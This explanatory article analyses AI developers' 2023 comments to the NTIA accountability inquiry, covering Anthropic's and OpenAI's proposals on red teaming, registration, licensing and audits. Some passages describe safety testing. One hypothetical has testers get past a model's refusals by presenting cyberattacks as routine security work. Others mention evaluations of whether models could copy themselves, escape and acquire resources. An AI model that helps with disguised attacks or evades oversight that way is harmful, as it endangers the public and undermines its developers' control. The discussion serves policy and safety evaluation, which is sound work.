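# AI developers' comments to the 2023 NTIA inquiry on AI accountability

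## The 2023 inquiry and the terms it used

In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, asked the public how audits, certification and other checks could make artificial intelligence (AI) systems trustworthy. By mid-June it had received more than 1,400 written comments. A handful came from companies that build advanced AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. These companies said which tests and outside checks they thought the law should require of them and which it should leave to their judgement.

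### What NTIA can and cannot do

NTIA is mainly a telecommunications agency. *The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA)* (Zhu 2022), a Congressional Research Service study, divides the agency's work into four areas: managing the radio frequencies that federal agencies use, distributing broadband grants, advising the president on telecommunications and information policy, and conducting research. Congress had given NTIA more than $48 billion to distribute in grants, compared with $50 million for its own salaries and expenses in 2022.

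Nothing in the list of NTIA's functions in the U.S. Code gives it power over AI companies. It can assign and revoke frequencies for government radio stations, which binds other federal agencies. Most of its other functions are to advise, study, coordinate or recommend. The one closest to AI lets NTIA study the convergence of computer and communications technology and make recommendations about it. Zhu contrasts this with the Federal Communications Commission, which Congress empowered to write rules for communications companies, investigate them and enforce the law against them. AFP's *US weighs rules for ChatGPT-like AI* (2023) described the inquiry as a first step by "US regulators" towards new rules, but NTIA does not regulate AI companies and could not have written the rules itself.

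In its comment, the Center for Growth and Opportunity (2023), a research centre at Utah State University, pointed out that NTIA cannot impose binding rules and that its report would have only persuasive value. The Center gave this as one reason for the inquiry to concentrate on market-based measures, such as audits that companies buy voluntarily to win customers. The premise is correct, but the conclusion does not follow, since an adviser can recommend a law as easily as a voluntary code. NTIA's head described the agency's job this way in *Remarks of Assistant Secretary Alan Davidson AI Accountability* (Davidson, 2023), saying that it thinks about "what the law ought to say" as well as what it says already.

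### Why NTIA opened the inquiry

Davidson gave that speech in Pittsburgh on 11 April 2023 to launch the inquiry. His main complaint was that AI systems are opaque, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a system performs as its maker claims. He listed familiar harms: biased mortgage-approval algorithms had led to more refusals for communities of colour, hiring tools that screened for "personality traits" had violated disability law, and people had used AI to make deceptive images, audio and video. He also worried about timing, because Europe and the American states were already moving ahead with their own AI policies and he wanted a federal one.

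ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI had released the previous November, made the subject urgent. Shepardson and Bartz reported for Reuters in *US begins study of possible rules to regulate AI like ChatGPT* that it had become the fastest-growing consumer application in history, with more than 100 million monthly users. A week before the inquiry opened, President Biden had said that technology companies are responsible for making sure their products are safe before releasing them to the public. On 16 May, about halfway through the comment period, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rules for AI.

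At the time, no US law required developers to test a general-purpose model (one that can write, translate and program on request) before releasing it. Existing duties covered particular uses. New York City had a law requiring bias audits of certain automated hiring tools, and Colorado had one requiring insurers to test their algorithms for unfair discrimination. The Federal Reserve had issued guidance to banks in 2011 on the risks of their models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and standards, had published a framework for managing AI risks in January 2023, but following it was voluntary.

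### The request for comment

A request for comment is a public notice in which an agency asks questions and invites written answers. NTIA published its request in the Federal Register (2023), the government's daily journal, on 13 April and accepted answers until 12 June. It contained 34 questions, many in several parts, under six headings ranging from the purpose of accountability measures to the policies government should adopt.

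The inquiry was about AI assurance, meaning evidence given to outsiders that a system does what its maker claims or meets set criteria. NTIA's main comparison was with financial audits. A company prepares its accounts under common accounting rules, an outside auditor with access to the books checks them, and investors who will never see the books can then rely on the result. Davidson said that finance had needed policy to achieve this and that policy "may be necessary for AI". NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023), the web page that accompanied the notice, states more firmly that AI accountability will require policy and governance, as financial accountability did.

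In the notice, NTIA was more cautious about comparing AI audits to financial audits. Financial auditors follow fairly uniform practices, but NTIA expected AI checks to vary considerably, at least in the near term, because people use AI systems for so many purposes. It also said AI auditors might lack access to the system and its data, enough qualified colleagues, and adequate standards to audit against, all of which financial audits depend on. NTIA warned that audits with too narrow a scope can create a false sense of assurance. In Question 12, it asked which aspects of financial assurance would make useful and achievable models for AI.

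Two of the inquiry's questions covered testing before release. In question 16, NTIA asked at what stage of design, development and deployment an audit or assessment should happen, and how often. In question 18, it asked whether AI systems, especially riskier ones, should be released with quality assurance certifications.

Several questions dealt with auditors' access. NTIA distinguished "black box" audits, which outsiders conduct without the company's help, from "white box" audits, in which the company cooperates and gives them substantial access to its models and processes. It asked what stops information from reaching outside examiners (question 21), what hinders independent audits of either kind (question 24), and whether trade secrets and non-disclosure agreements are obstacles (question 27). It also asked what audits cost and who should pay (question 28).

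NTIA raised the issue of whether accountability measures should be compulsory somewhat indirectly. Question 17 included the words "whether voluntary or mandatory" only as a parenthesis, in a sentence about fitting measures to the level of risk. Question 30 was more direct, asking what role government policy should have, "if any". Its parts asked whether regulation should mandate accountability measures or work by other means, such as wider access for auditors, and whether rules should apply sector by sector or across the whole economy. They also asked what a federal AI law should contain and which agency should enforce it. A company could easily use its answer to give its views on compulsory testing or avoid the subject.

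Most of the notice reads as though its drafters had hiring, lending and housing algorithms in mind. NTIA said AI audits commonly covered bias, effectiveness, privacy and explainability. Only question 5 named large language models such as ChatGPT, and it was about how to inform people when other companies build such models into their own products. None of the 34 questions uses the words "red teaming" or mentions the computing power used to train a model. NTIA's publicity was a little broader. In ANSI (2023), the American National Standards Institute told its readers that the topics included what "trust and safety testing" AI developers and their business clients should conduct. But companies that wrote at length about attacking their own models before release, or about special duties for the largest ones, were largely raising these subjects themselves.

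### The main terms

Eight terms recur in the comments and in the argument that followed.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Any systematic test of what a model can do, how it behaves or what harm it could cause | A developer puts 1,000 medical questions to a model and scores the answers |
| Red teaming | Testing in which people deliberately try to make a model fail or behave harmfully; external if they come from outside the developer | Security specialists spend two weeks trying to get a chatbot to write malicious software |
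| Audit | A check of a system or organisation against stated claims or criteria; independent if the auditor is separate from the developer | An outside firm checks a hiring tool against a rule on discrimination |
| Certification | A formal statement by an authorised body that a system, organisation or auditor meets a standard | A standards body attests that a company's risk management meets its published standard |
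| Foundation model | A model that learns from broad data and that people can adapt to many tasks | GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model |
| Developer | The organisation that builds a model | OpenAI, for the models behind ChatGPT |
| Deployer | The organisation that puts a model to use in a product or decision | A bank that runs its customer service on another company's model |
| Training compute | The total arithmetic that goes into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP) | About 3 × 10²³ FLOP for a model of GPT-3's size |

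A hiring tool shows how the first four terms fit together. Suppose a large batch of test applications shows that the tool accepts 50% of men and 35% of women. That is an evaluation, which measures the rates without judging whether they are acceptable. An auditor compares them with a criterion, such as the four-fifths rule in US employment practice, under which any group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. Here the ratio is 35 to 50, or 70%, so the tool fails. Red teamers would look for problems, perhaps by changing the layout of a CV to see whether the score changes. Certification would come last, with a certifying body formally attesting that a tool meets the standard. A general-purpose model can also be evaluated and red-teamed, but an auditor needs a criterion, and in 2023 few criteria for such models were as well established as the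 four-fifths rule.

"Audit" has the least settled meaning of these terms. NTIA noted in the *Federal Register* that the word had no standard definition. People often used "assessment" for a company's internal review and "audit" for an external one, though insiders and outsiders carry out both. NTIA later adopted a narrower meaning, and *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024) uses "audit" only for independent evaluations. The companies wrote their comments before that, so one that endorsed "audits" in June 2023 might have meant a review by an outside firm or by its own staff, which are very different commitments.

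Even "independent" is a matter of degree. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) explains that independence depends largely on whether the developer controls which systems are examined and what questions the examiners may ask. Outside experts whom a developer hires for two weeks to test a version of the model it has picked are external red teamers, but they are much less independent than an inspector who can choose what to examine.

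The distinction between developer and deployer matters because a developer may not foresee what a customer will do with its model, and a deployer may know little about how the model was trained. One company can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. In question 15, NTIA asked where accountability efforts should focus along the chain from developer to deployer. In answering, a company takes a position on whether the duty should fall on itself or on its customers.

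Training compute, unlike the other terms, is a plain quantity. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 175 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion operations, the 3 × 10²³ shown in the table. A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model, so it appeals to people who want to decide in advance which models a rule should cover.

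### Who answered, and how to read the answers

On 16 June NTIA (2023) announced that it had received roughly 1,447 comments. NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024) reports that about 1,250 were from individuals writing for themselves and about 175 from organisations or people writing on behalf of an institution. Of those 175, industry and its trade associations sent about 48%, advocacy groups 37%, and universities and other research organisations 15%. Industry therefore sent about 84 comments, around 6% of the total, and only a few of these came from the developers of the most advanced models. An NTIA employee read every comment.

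A comment is advice that binds neither the company that files it nor the agency that receives it. A company could recommend an idea to NTIA and later oppose a bill that contained it. A proposal could become a duty only if Congress passed a law or an agency with rule-making power used it, and NTIA could only recommend that they act. The comments were all published on a public website, and NTIA asked commenters to leave out confidential information, so these are positions that the companies were content for customers, rivals and legislators to read.

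The companies' proposals differ most in how firmly they would bind the company making them, and can be placed on a scale of four positions. For example, a proposal for external red teaming before release is mandatory if the company wants the law to require such testing now. It is conditional if the company would accept a legal requirement once a stated condition is met, such as NIST publishing a standard for the tests or models reaching a certain level of capability. It is voluntary if the company recommends the testing, or already does it, but would leave the choice to each developer. The fourth position, "not addressed", applies when a company did not discuss the measure. NTIA had told commenters that they need not answer every question, so a company's silence on a measure is not evidence of opposition.

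## Anthropic's proposal to require outside red teaming before release

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked the government to impose several legal duties on companies like itself. Its 21-page *AI Accountability Policy Comment* answers eleven of NTIA's questions individually and covers three more in an opening summary. Anthropic limited its advice to highly capable, general-purpose models, so the comment barely mentions the hiring and lending algorithms that prompted much of NTIA's notice.

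Anthropic's most unusual request was a law requiring external red teaming before a developer releases an advanced model. *Lab Statements on AI Governance*, by Wei, Moulange and colleagues, compared the public positions of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic later in 2023. All three companies supported red teaming before release, but only Anthropic was recorded as wanting it mandated. The search took nine person-hours, so it may have missed statements by the other two. The comparison also omits Anthropic's condition that good outside red teaming be available before the requirement took effect, which weakens the request considerably.

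Anthropic proposed five legal duties in all:

| Duty | Who would owe it | To whom | When | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External red teaming | Developers releasing advanced AI systems | NIST or outside researchers, who would do the testing | Before release | Conditional on outside capacity |
| Disclosure of evaluation methods and results | Companies "deploying AI systems" | Not named | In the near term | Mandatory |
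| Registration of large training runs | Developers | The government of their home country | Before training starts | Mandatory, once a registry exists |
| Secure software development | Developers of frontier (the most advanced) systems | Not named | Throughout development | Mandatory |
| Evaluation against a risk threshold | Developers of all models | Regulators, if a model fails | Before deployment | Conditional on a threshold |

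Anthropic did not name an agency to enforce these duties. It suggested NIST for standards and testing, but NIST is not a regulator and cannot punish a company that skips a test.

### How the duties would work

Anthropic suggested two ways to organise the red teaming. NIST could run it centrally, coordinating experts and keeping a shared record of known threats. Alternatively, outside researchers could test models through an API, which lets their software send requests to a model on the developer's computers. A central body could put every developer through the same tests. Outside researchers would bring more varied expertise, but Anthropic did not say who would choose them or how much testing would satisfy the law.

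Anthropic proposed requiring developers to have independent groups try to break a model before deployment "so issues can be addressed". It did not say that the model had to withstand this red teaming. Under this requirement alone, a developer could still release a model after receiving an alarming report.

Anthropic's chief executive soon asked for more, telling a Senate subcommittee on 25 July that new models should have to pass safety tests both during development and before release (Amodei 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*). He said legislation could require this of all models. He accepted that strict standards might substantially slow AI development, which he said "may be a necessary outcome". The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* quotes him as adding that third parties and national security experts in government should conduct some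 of the tests.

The disclosure duty was the easiest to meet immediately because developers already had evaluation results to report. Anthropic wanted the law to require companies to disclose their methods and results so that researchers and policymakers could see where existing tests fell short. Companies could withhold this information from the public if publishing it would compromise their intellectual property or confidential information. Anthropic did not say who would receive the private version or who would check confidentiality claims. If only officials saw the results, the researchers the duty was meant to help would learn nothing. The phrase "companies deploying AI systems" is also vague because it could include Anthropic's business customers, though Anthropic probably meant the companies that release the models.

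Registration would come much earlier in a model's life. Before starting a large training run (Anthropic suggested 10²⁶ FLOP as a plausible cutoff for the time being), a developer would give its home government details such as:

- the model's size and type
- the total computing power
- the intended completion date
- a safety plan and risk assessment
- procedures for monitoring the run and halting it
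- the team members responsible

The government would keep the registry entries secret and protect them against theft and espionage, although the commitment to register could be public. Anthropic argued that new capabilities, some serious enough to concern national security, tend to appear in new and larger models, so regulators should know when such a model is coming.

Under the registration Anthropic described, developers would notify the government of a training run but would not need its permission. Officials who disliked a safety plan would have had no stated power to stop the run. Anthropic also listed stronger measures that government "could also explore", among them a registry of advanced AI chips, safety verification of large training runs, on-site or remote monitoring, and enforcement against developers who broke the rules. *Charting a path to AI accountability*, the public summary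 on Anthropic's website, changed the heading "Require pre-registration" to "Establish pre-registration", but it kept nearly all the details beneath the heading and still called for mandatory red teaming.

For security, Anthropic wanted regulators to require that frontier systems follow two existing frameworks from ordinary software practice, NIST's Secure Software Development Framework and Supply Chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA). Together these would oblige a developer to assess threats, restrict access, watch for new attacks, and document and justify changes. A cryptographic signature would let users and regulators trace a system back to its maker. Anthropic also recommended that two people approve any access to a model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies them has the model. It said AI companies "should adopt" this practice, which is weaker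 than its language on the two frameworks.

### Outside testers first

Anthropic wanted to delay the red-teaming duty because too few people outside the companies could carry it out. Good red teaming takes knowledge of a subject, such as biology or hacking, and skill at drawing bad behaviour out of a model. Anthropic said the second skill was rare and that red-teaming talent was "almost exclusively within private AI labs". If the duty had taken effect in the summer of 2023, most of the qualified testers would have been employees of the developers or their competitors.

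The argument for waiting is reasonable, but Anthropic set no date for the requirement to begin, and did not say how many outside teams would be enough or who would decide whether the available testing was "high-quality". The companies that the requirement would bind also employed the people whom outside teams would need to recruit, so when it took effect would have depended partly on those companies.

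Anthropic's main proposed remedy was government funding. In April, its *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST* (2023) had asked Congress for 22 more AI positions at NIST and $15 million more than the agency's AI programmes received in 2023. NIST had already requested about half of those positions and a third of the money. Anthropic estimated that the increase would double NIST's AI staff. It wanted them to build, among other things, a testbed that developers could voluntarily use to check language models before release. The June comment proposed NIST as a possible host for compulsory red teaming and referred readers to the April request without giving a larger figure.

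President Biden later ordered NIST to write standards for red teaming before release. Fortune's *Anthropic calls for AI red teaming to be standardized* (2024) reported in June 2024 that the standards were not ready and that nobody had said when they would be. NTIA cited Anthropic's remark about talent in its 2024 report. It favoured federal support for independent red teaming and called the order of such steps an urgent question.

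Anthropic has since replaced the open-ended condition with a deadline. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposed that large developers engage at least one qualified independent evaluator within six months of a law's enactment, while acknowledging that a mature field of evaluators still did not exist. The duty differs from the 2023 one, since the evaluator would mainly review the developer's own assessment of catastrophic risks, with access to its most capable models. But the deadline addresses the weakness in the earlier plan, which waited for outside evaluators to appear without giving them a reason to set up in business. A firm date gives them the prospect of paying clients.

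### The decision rule

Red teaming would tell a developer what was wrong with a model. A separate proposal dealt with whether the model could be released, and Anthropic set it out in roughly four steps:

1. Researchers, with more public funding, develop safety evaluations that are good enough to support a risk threshold.
2. The law then requires developers to evaluate all models against that threshold.
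3. If a model falls below it, existing safety standards are probably sufficient. Someone verifies that the model complies with them, and the developer deploys it.
4. If a model exceeds the threshold and its safety assessments and safeguards are inadequate, deployment halts. Regulators receive notice, review the model at once and supervise the developer more closely. The model can go out only after somebody has determined what safeguards it needs.

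Anthropic suggested testing whether models could launch cyberattacks, design weapons, or copy themselves onto the internet and earn money there. If the threshold were 10 successes in 50 simulated cyberattacks without human help, a customer-service model that succeeded in 2 would fall below it. Its developer would then show that the model meets the existing standards and release it.

A second developer builds a programming model that succeeds in 20. The developer has trained it to refuse requests for attacks, but testers get around the refusals by describing the attacks as routine security work, and the model still succeeds in 18. Because the model is over the threshold and its safeguards fail, the developer halts the release and notifies regulators. It then adds a filter that detects attack code and begins checking the identity of customers who want security tools. In a new test, the testers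 get only 1 success, so the release can go ahead. Anthropic advised that adding or removing a filter might call for a new audit even if the model had not been retrained, because the change can greatly affect the results.

Anthropic did not say what should happen in a third case, when a model is above the threshold but has adequate safeguards, as the programming model would have been if its refusals had held. The wording implies that the developer could release it. It is also unclear who would judge the safeguards, though the phrase "before allowing deployment" suggests that Anthropic had a regulator in mind. In that case, the developer would need official approval for its riskiest models, which is close to a licence. If the developer judged the safeguards instead, the rule would amount to a promise by the developer to stop and report itself.

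The word "existing" in the third step is also a problem because US law had no such standards for general-purpose models, so there would have been little compliance to verify unless the other duties were already in force. A low score may also only mean that the testers were not skilled enough. Anthropic acknowledged this about red teaming, noting that failing to elicit dangerous information does not prove that a model is free of such vulnerabilities.

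Anthropic did not propose a level for the threshold in 2023. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), a confidential Anthropic proposal that Politico obtained would block models only if they threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Applying those limits still requires judging which test results indicate that much danger, the question Anthropic had wanted researched first in 2023.

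### What Anthropic would not mandate

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its inner workings. Anthropic works on mechanistic interpretability, which aims to turn the network's calculations into algorithms that a person can follow. It could eventually reveal deception or unknown capabilities that testing from the outside misses. Anthropic nevertheless opposed any law requiring interpretable models. It said developers could not comply and that nobody knew when they would be able to. Researchers also did not know how to measure interpretability, so a regulator could not tell whether a model complied. The company warned governments about "explanations" that offer no real insight into a model, and a premature mandate would give developers a reason to produce them.

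Anthropic wanted outside red teaming to become mandatory in due course, even though, like full interpretability, it was not ready in 2023. Red teamers already existed, and money and time could fix the shortage of independent ones, whereas full interpretability was an unsolved scientific problem. Anthropic left room for a later interpretability requirement, saying it might be reasonable to demand some degree of explainability from models above a certain capability level, partly because this would push companies to invest in the research.

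Anthropic wanted the government to fund interpretability work at universities, nonprofits and companies. It described itself as a leader in the field, so it might have benefited from this funding. A commenter raised this possible bias on the forum LessWrong, where a reader had reposted the company's summary under the title *Charting a path to AI accountability*. The commenter also worried that published interpretability research might help developers build more powerful models sooner. The bias is plausible, but it does not weaken the argument against requiring interpretability, since a company ahead of its rivals in the field would have had more to gain from a requirement.

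Anthropic also urged policymakers not to define "static standards" for AI accountability. Yet its summary recommended that, in the long term, agencies such as NIST develop a "top-down" set of evaluation standards for companies to comply with. (The website version dropped "top-down".) These recommendations are consistent if NIST keeps revising the standards as models change, but Anthropic did not say how often NIST should do this or what a developer should do if the standards change during a long training run.

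### What Anthropic asked of government

Much of the comment recommends government action or funding, starting with better evaluations. Anthropic said that seven doctoral students and a professor had spent six months building one test of social bias, and that there was still no working public version, so each developer had to write its own. It asked for grants to develop evaluations and for a survey of which existing ones are scientifically valid and for what purpose. It also supported the National AI Research Resource, a proposed public computing facility, because few academics could afford to train or study large models.

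Anthropic asked regulators to explain what cooperation on safety was already allowed under antitrust law, a request that cost nothing. It did not ask for an exemption. Competitors who agree on how to run their businesses risk breaking antitrust law, even if their aim is safety. For instance, if two developers agreed to hold back any model that failed a certain test, a prosecutor might treat that as an agreement to restrict supply.

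Anthropic was wary of certification. It feared a patchwork of national schemes and cited early drafts of the European Union's AI Act, which Anthropic said would have required developers to train products for the European market on European data alone. It wanted the United States to work with the EU and other allies on standards that each would recognise.

### Liability and whistleblowers

Anthropic opposed making developers solely liable for harm. It argued that developers cannot foresee every use, so businesses that build on a model should expect some liability for harm from their own uses, and end users have a duty of care too. Each party's share of liability could depend on how much a customer has adapted the model, including by adding new data, how carefully each business vets its customers, and what the model is ultimately used for.

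Anthropic's terms of use show how this might work. They prohibited customers from using its models to determine financial eligibility. If a lender ignored the ban, retrained the model on its own loan records and unfairly turned away applicants, most of the blame would fall on the lender. Anthropic would be in a weaker position if it had sold the lender access without asking what it was for. This approach suits developers because it moves part of the cost of harm to customers. But Anthropic also said that carefully designed liability rules might penalise companies for failing to evaluate their systems adequately or to disclose the risks, which would expose developers further. A developer could then be liable for poor testing, which is within its control, even where it shared liability for what customers did.

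Anthropic's support for whistleblowers was more tentative. It said legal protection "could prove crucial" to compliance once auditing rules were in place, and that employees needed a way to report serious violations to a competent authority, but only after exhausting the company's internal procedures. An engineer who learned on a Friday that her employer would release a failed model on Monday might not have time to do that. Whistleblower protection is also missing from the comment's opening summary and its lists of recommendations. In its 2026 framework, Anthropic proposed banning retaliation against anyone who reports in good faith to the authorities, and did not require them to use internal procedures first.

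### Compulsory tests and joint research

The comment's positions on how companies should work with outside testers are the hardest to reconcile. Anthropic wanted independent groups to attack models before release, and deployment to halt when a dangerous model lacked adequate safeguards. But it advised that, at least in the near term, the search for a model's hidden capabilities should be "a joint scientific research process" between auditors and AI companies "rather than a compliance exercise". Auditors could set the goals, and the companies would use their expertise to test their own systems.

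Anthropic based this advice on its work since November 2022 with the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, to evaluate whether its model could copy itself and acquire resources. It had found that auditors still relied heavily on the staff of the companies they were examining. An outsider working alone might miss abilities that the model's builders could bring out quickly, but those builders would be searching for evidence that could stop the release of their own product. Anthropic recognised this conflict of interest and suggested temporary staff exchanges between companies and auditors. These would spread the expertise, though an auditor who spends months among a developer's staff may become reluctant to fail their model.

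Some of the contradiction disappears if companies and auditors first develop the tests together and the law then makes them compulsory once they are reliable. But Anthropic did not say what would determine when to move from the first stage to the second, and a developer that preferred research to compliance could argue for a long time that the tests were not ready.

Anthropic's views on auditors are also in tension. It wanted them to be "robust but lightweight" and to catch threats "without undermining US competitiveness". In the LessWrong discussion, the same commenter called the competitiveness clause a possible loophole, and a developer might use it to resist a slow or expensive audit. Elsewhere, Anthropic suggested two ways to protect trade secrets. Companies might certify their own compliance with audits, which would remove the outside check that Anthropic wanted the law to require.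 Alternatively, auditors might work under non-disclosure agreements and publish only their main findings, which would keep the check but give the public less information.

The idea of embedding outside evaluators in companies has lasted better than self-certification. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) listed embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation, alongside compulsory risk assessment and testing. He said that Anthropic had already begun working with some evaluators voluntarily.

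## OpenAI's proposal of voluntary testing now and licences later

OpenAI tested its models before release, with outside help, but it did not ask the government to require such tests of any model then in use. Most of its six-page *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) covers the company's own practices and the questions it considered unsettled. The only new legal duties OpenAI endorsed were registration and licensing for future models, which it left to the final section. A month earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had made licensing the centrepiece of his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*.

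### What OpenAI said it already did

By the time it commented, OpenAI had published two system cards, one for the image generator DALL-E 2 and one for GPT-4, its most advanced language model. A system card describes how an AI system behaves, what risks it poses and what the developer has done about them. OpenAI thought a card should usually cover the whole system and not only the model, because a model's effects also depend on access controls, use policies and monitoring. For example, a model that can write fraudulent emails does less harm on a service monitored for fraud than as a file anyone can download. OpenAI said outsiders could reasonably expect this kind of information, but it did not propose a law requiring developers to publish it.

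For red teaming, OpenAI used its own staff, including people independent of the team that built the system, and outside testers with early access. Most of the outside testers were academics or industry professionals. They were not very independent of OpenAI, which chose them for their research or practical experience, assessed their findings and made changes "where appropriate".

GPT-4 had the most extensive testing. Altman (2023) said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* that OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating and improving it before release. Outside experts tested it for false statements, hateful content, disinformation and information that could help spread weapons. The Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that also worked with Anthropic, ran a preliminary evaluation of whether GPT-4 could carry out certain actions autonomously.

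OpenAI also ran automated evaluations, which measured how readily a model produced erotic, hateful or self-harm content. When red teamers found a new problem, the company could turn it into an automated test and run it on later versions. It used the results to help decide which version to release. Altman reported that GPT-4 refused more than 99% of requests for content that OpenAI's policies disallowed. That figure measures compliance with the company's own content rules and is weak evidence about severe dangers such as cyberattacks. OpenAI said it was still "exploring and building" evaluations for dangerous capabilities, and it listed them among its open challenges.

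OpenAI's usage policies banned harmful uses by customers, and the company relied on human reviewers and software to find violations. A repeat offender could receive a warning, a temporary suspension or a ban.

None of these practices included a fixed pass mark. After the Senate hearing, Senator John Kennedy asked for a list of the tests a model had to pass before release. In *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) replied on 22 June by describing how OpenAI made its decisions. A safety board reviewed models likely to have much greater or more novel capabilities than earlier ones, but not models similar to those already in use. OpenAI sometimes set a numerical target, such as a refusal rate. At other times it released a model once it believed its understanding of the risks had settled and its safeguards were sufficient. An outsider could not have used the second approach to show that a model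 had failed.

### Voluntary commitments while laws were being made

OpenAI told NTIA that it saw "a role for ourselves and other companies" in making voluntary commitments on pre-deployment testing, content provenance, and trust and safety. Content provenance means showing where an image, recording or text came from and whether AI made it, and trust and safety means preventing abuse of a service. Companies could make these commitments while governments were still reconciling their approaches and before any new laws took full effect.

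OpenAI argued for this only briefly and did not draft the commitments. It proposed no minimum amount of testing and nobody to check that companies kept the commitments. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a statement from 22 May about AI systems far more capable than any that existed then, describes the sequence more fully. Companies would first volunteer to adopt some of the rules that a future international agency might impose, and individual countries would then implement them.

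The White House obtained eight such commitments from AI companies later in 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on how well their public conduct matched the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, but the average was 53%. A company that kept a promise without publicising it would have lost marks, so the scores may understate what companies did. Even so, OpenAI's lead over the average suggests that its record was a poor guide to how well voluntary commitments would work across the industry.

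### How the licence would work

OpenAI proposed licences for models "likely to prove more capable than models previously shown to be safe". The licences would not have covered GPT-4. Altman had told U.S. senators that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today", according to the official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*.

The comment does not specify who would decide whether a model had proved safe. The capability level above which developers need a licence would also rise over time. Once a licensed model proved safe, other developers could apparently build equally capable models without a licence, even if their safeguards were much worse. GPT-4's safety depended partly on training it to refuse harmful requests, and an equally capable model without that training could be much more dangerous.

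OpenAI suggested that the scale of computing resources was a promising basis for deciding which developers should face extra requirements. Altman told the senators that a threshold based on computing power would be the easiest to apply, though he would prefer one based on capabilities, such as the ability to help create new biological agents. But a developer would need the licence before creating the model, so a capability threshold would have to rely on a forecast of what the model could do.

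Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer might have to register a training run and disclose information about it before it began, so that policymakers could see what was coming and design effective rules. OpenAI did not say what information, whereas Anthropic listed specific details. OpenAI called it "crucial" to keep the disclosed information secure, which is firmer language than it used for the disclosure itself.

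OpenAI's proposed licence went further than Anthropic's registry, because a developer would need permission to proceed. Licensees might have to assess a model's risks before deployment, and adopt the best available security to prevent its theft and deployment safeguards to limit what users could do with it. OpenAI added that many other practices NTIA was considering might be suitable licence conditions, so the conditions could include audits. It compared the system to licensing in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking.

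The wording was tentative almost throughout:

| Measure | OpenAI's wording | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments on testing, provenance, and trust and safety | "we see a role" | Voluntary |
| Registration and licensing in general | "support the development of" | Conditional on a future, more capable model |
| Disclosure and registration of training runs | "could be appropriate to consider" | Conditional, and only for consideration |
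| A licence to create a model | "could be required" | Conditional on the same kind of model |
| Risk assessments and safeguards | "could be required" | Conditional on holding a licence |
| Licensing through computing providers | "could also be a powerful complementary tool" | Suggested as a means of enforcement |

OpenAI used the word "should" once in the licensing section, when it said that models with sufficiently dangerous capabilities should face "commensurate accountability requirements". It did not specify those requirements.

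Altman had been more definite at the hearing. Kennedy asked the witnesses what they would do if they were "queen or king for a day", and Altman said he would create an agency that could grant licences and take them away. He would also set specific tests that a model had to pass before deployment, such as whether it could copy itself and escape, and require independent audits against the safety thresholds. His written testimony tied licensing or registration to internal and external testing and to the publication of results. The comment to NTIA does not mention a pass mark or the power to revoke a licence, or name an agency. The formal filing therefore committed OpenAI to less, though some difference is understandable because Altman was answering a hypothetical question aloud.

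OpenAI said that a licensee might have to carry out a risk assessment, but not that a bad result would prevent release. For example, a developer planning a model well beyond GPT-4 could register the training run, obtain a licence, secure its computers, and then find before release that the model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. An agency might add a condition that blocks release in such a case. Without one, the licence would control who could build a model more tightly than which models reached the public.

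For enforcement, OpenAI suggested extending licensing requirements to computing providers, but did not explain how this would work. A cloud company might have to check a customer's licence before supplying enough processors for a very large training run, which could catch developers that had never applied for one. OpenAI's own supercomputing infrastructure came from Microsoft, which was also a major investor in the company, so a regulator would have needed a way to check Microsoft as well.

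### What OpenAI left open about outside assessors

OpenAI said independent assessments "may be increasingly valuable" as models became more capable. It counted assessments by a separate team within the same company as independent, as well as those by an outside firm. It raised several problems with third-party assessments but did not propose solutions.

It was unclear how to select assessors with suitable expertise and incentives. An assessor paid by the developer may hope for more work, and one employed by a competitor may want the model to fail. OpenAI did not say whether the developer, the government or someone else should choose the assessors. It also called the choice of criteria "an open area of exploration" that needed contributions from various groups. For instance, there was no agreed limit on how much help a model could give with a cyberattack.

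AI systems also change after an assessment. OpenAI introduced plugins that connect ChatGPT to other services. A few weeks later, according to Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified alongside Altman, an outside programmer built Auto-GPT, software that lets AI systems use the internet and source code. An assessment of the chatbot alone would have missed any risks this created. OpenAI said that assessments should consider how systems might evolve, but it did not say whether a change like this should trigger a new assessment.

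Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI did not ask for public money to build up outside testing or for a law that would later require it. It said it was "monitoring and considering" its own approach to assessments, although Altman had told the Senate four weeks earlier that he would make independent audits compulsory.

### Why licences would come later

The main argument for starting with voluntary testing and adding licences later is that regulation should be proportionate to risk. In *Governance of superintelligence*, OpenAI argued that existing systems carried risks similar to those of other internet technologies. It wanted to let companies and open-source projects develop models below a high capability threshold without licences or audits, which it called burdensome. A start-up might struggle to pay for a licence application. A regulator busy with hundreds of ordinary models would also have less time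 for the few that could cause a disaster.

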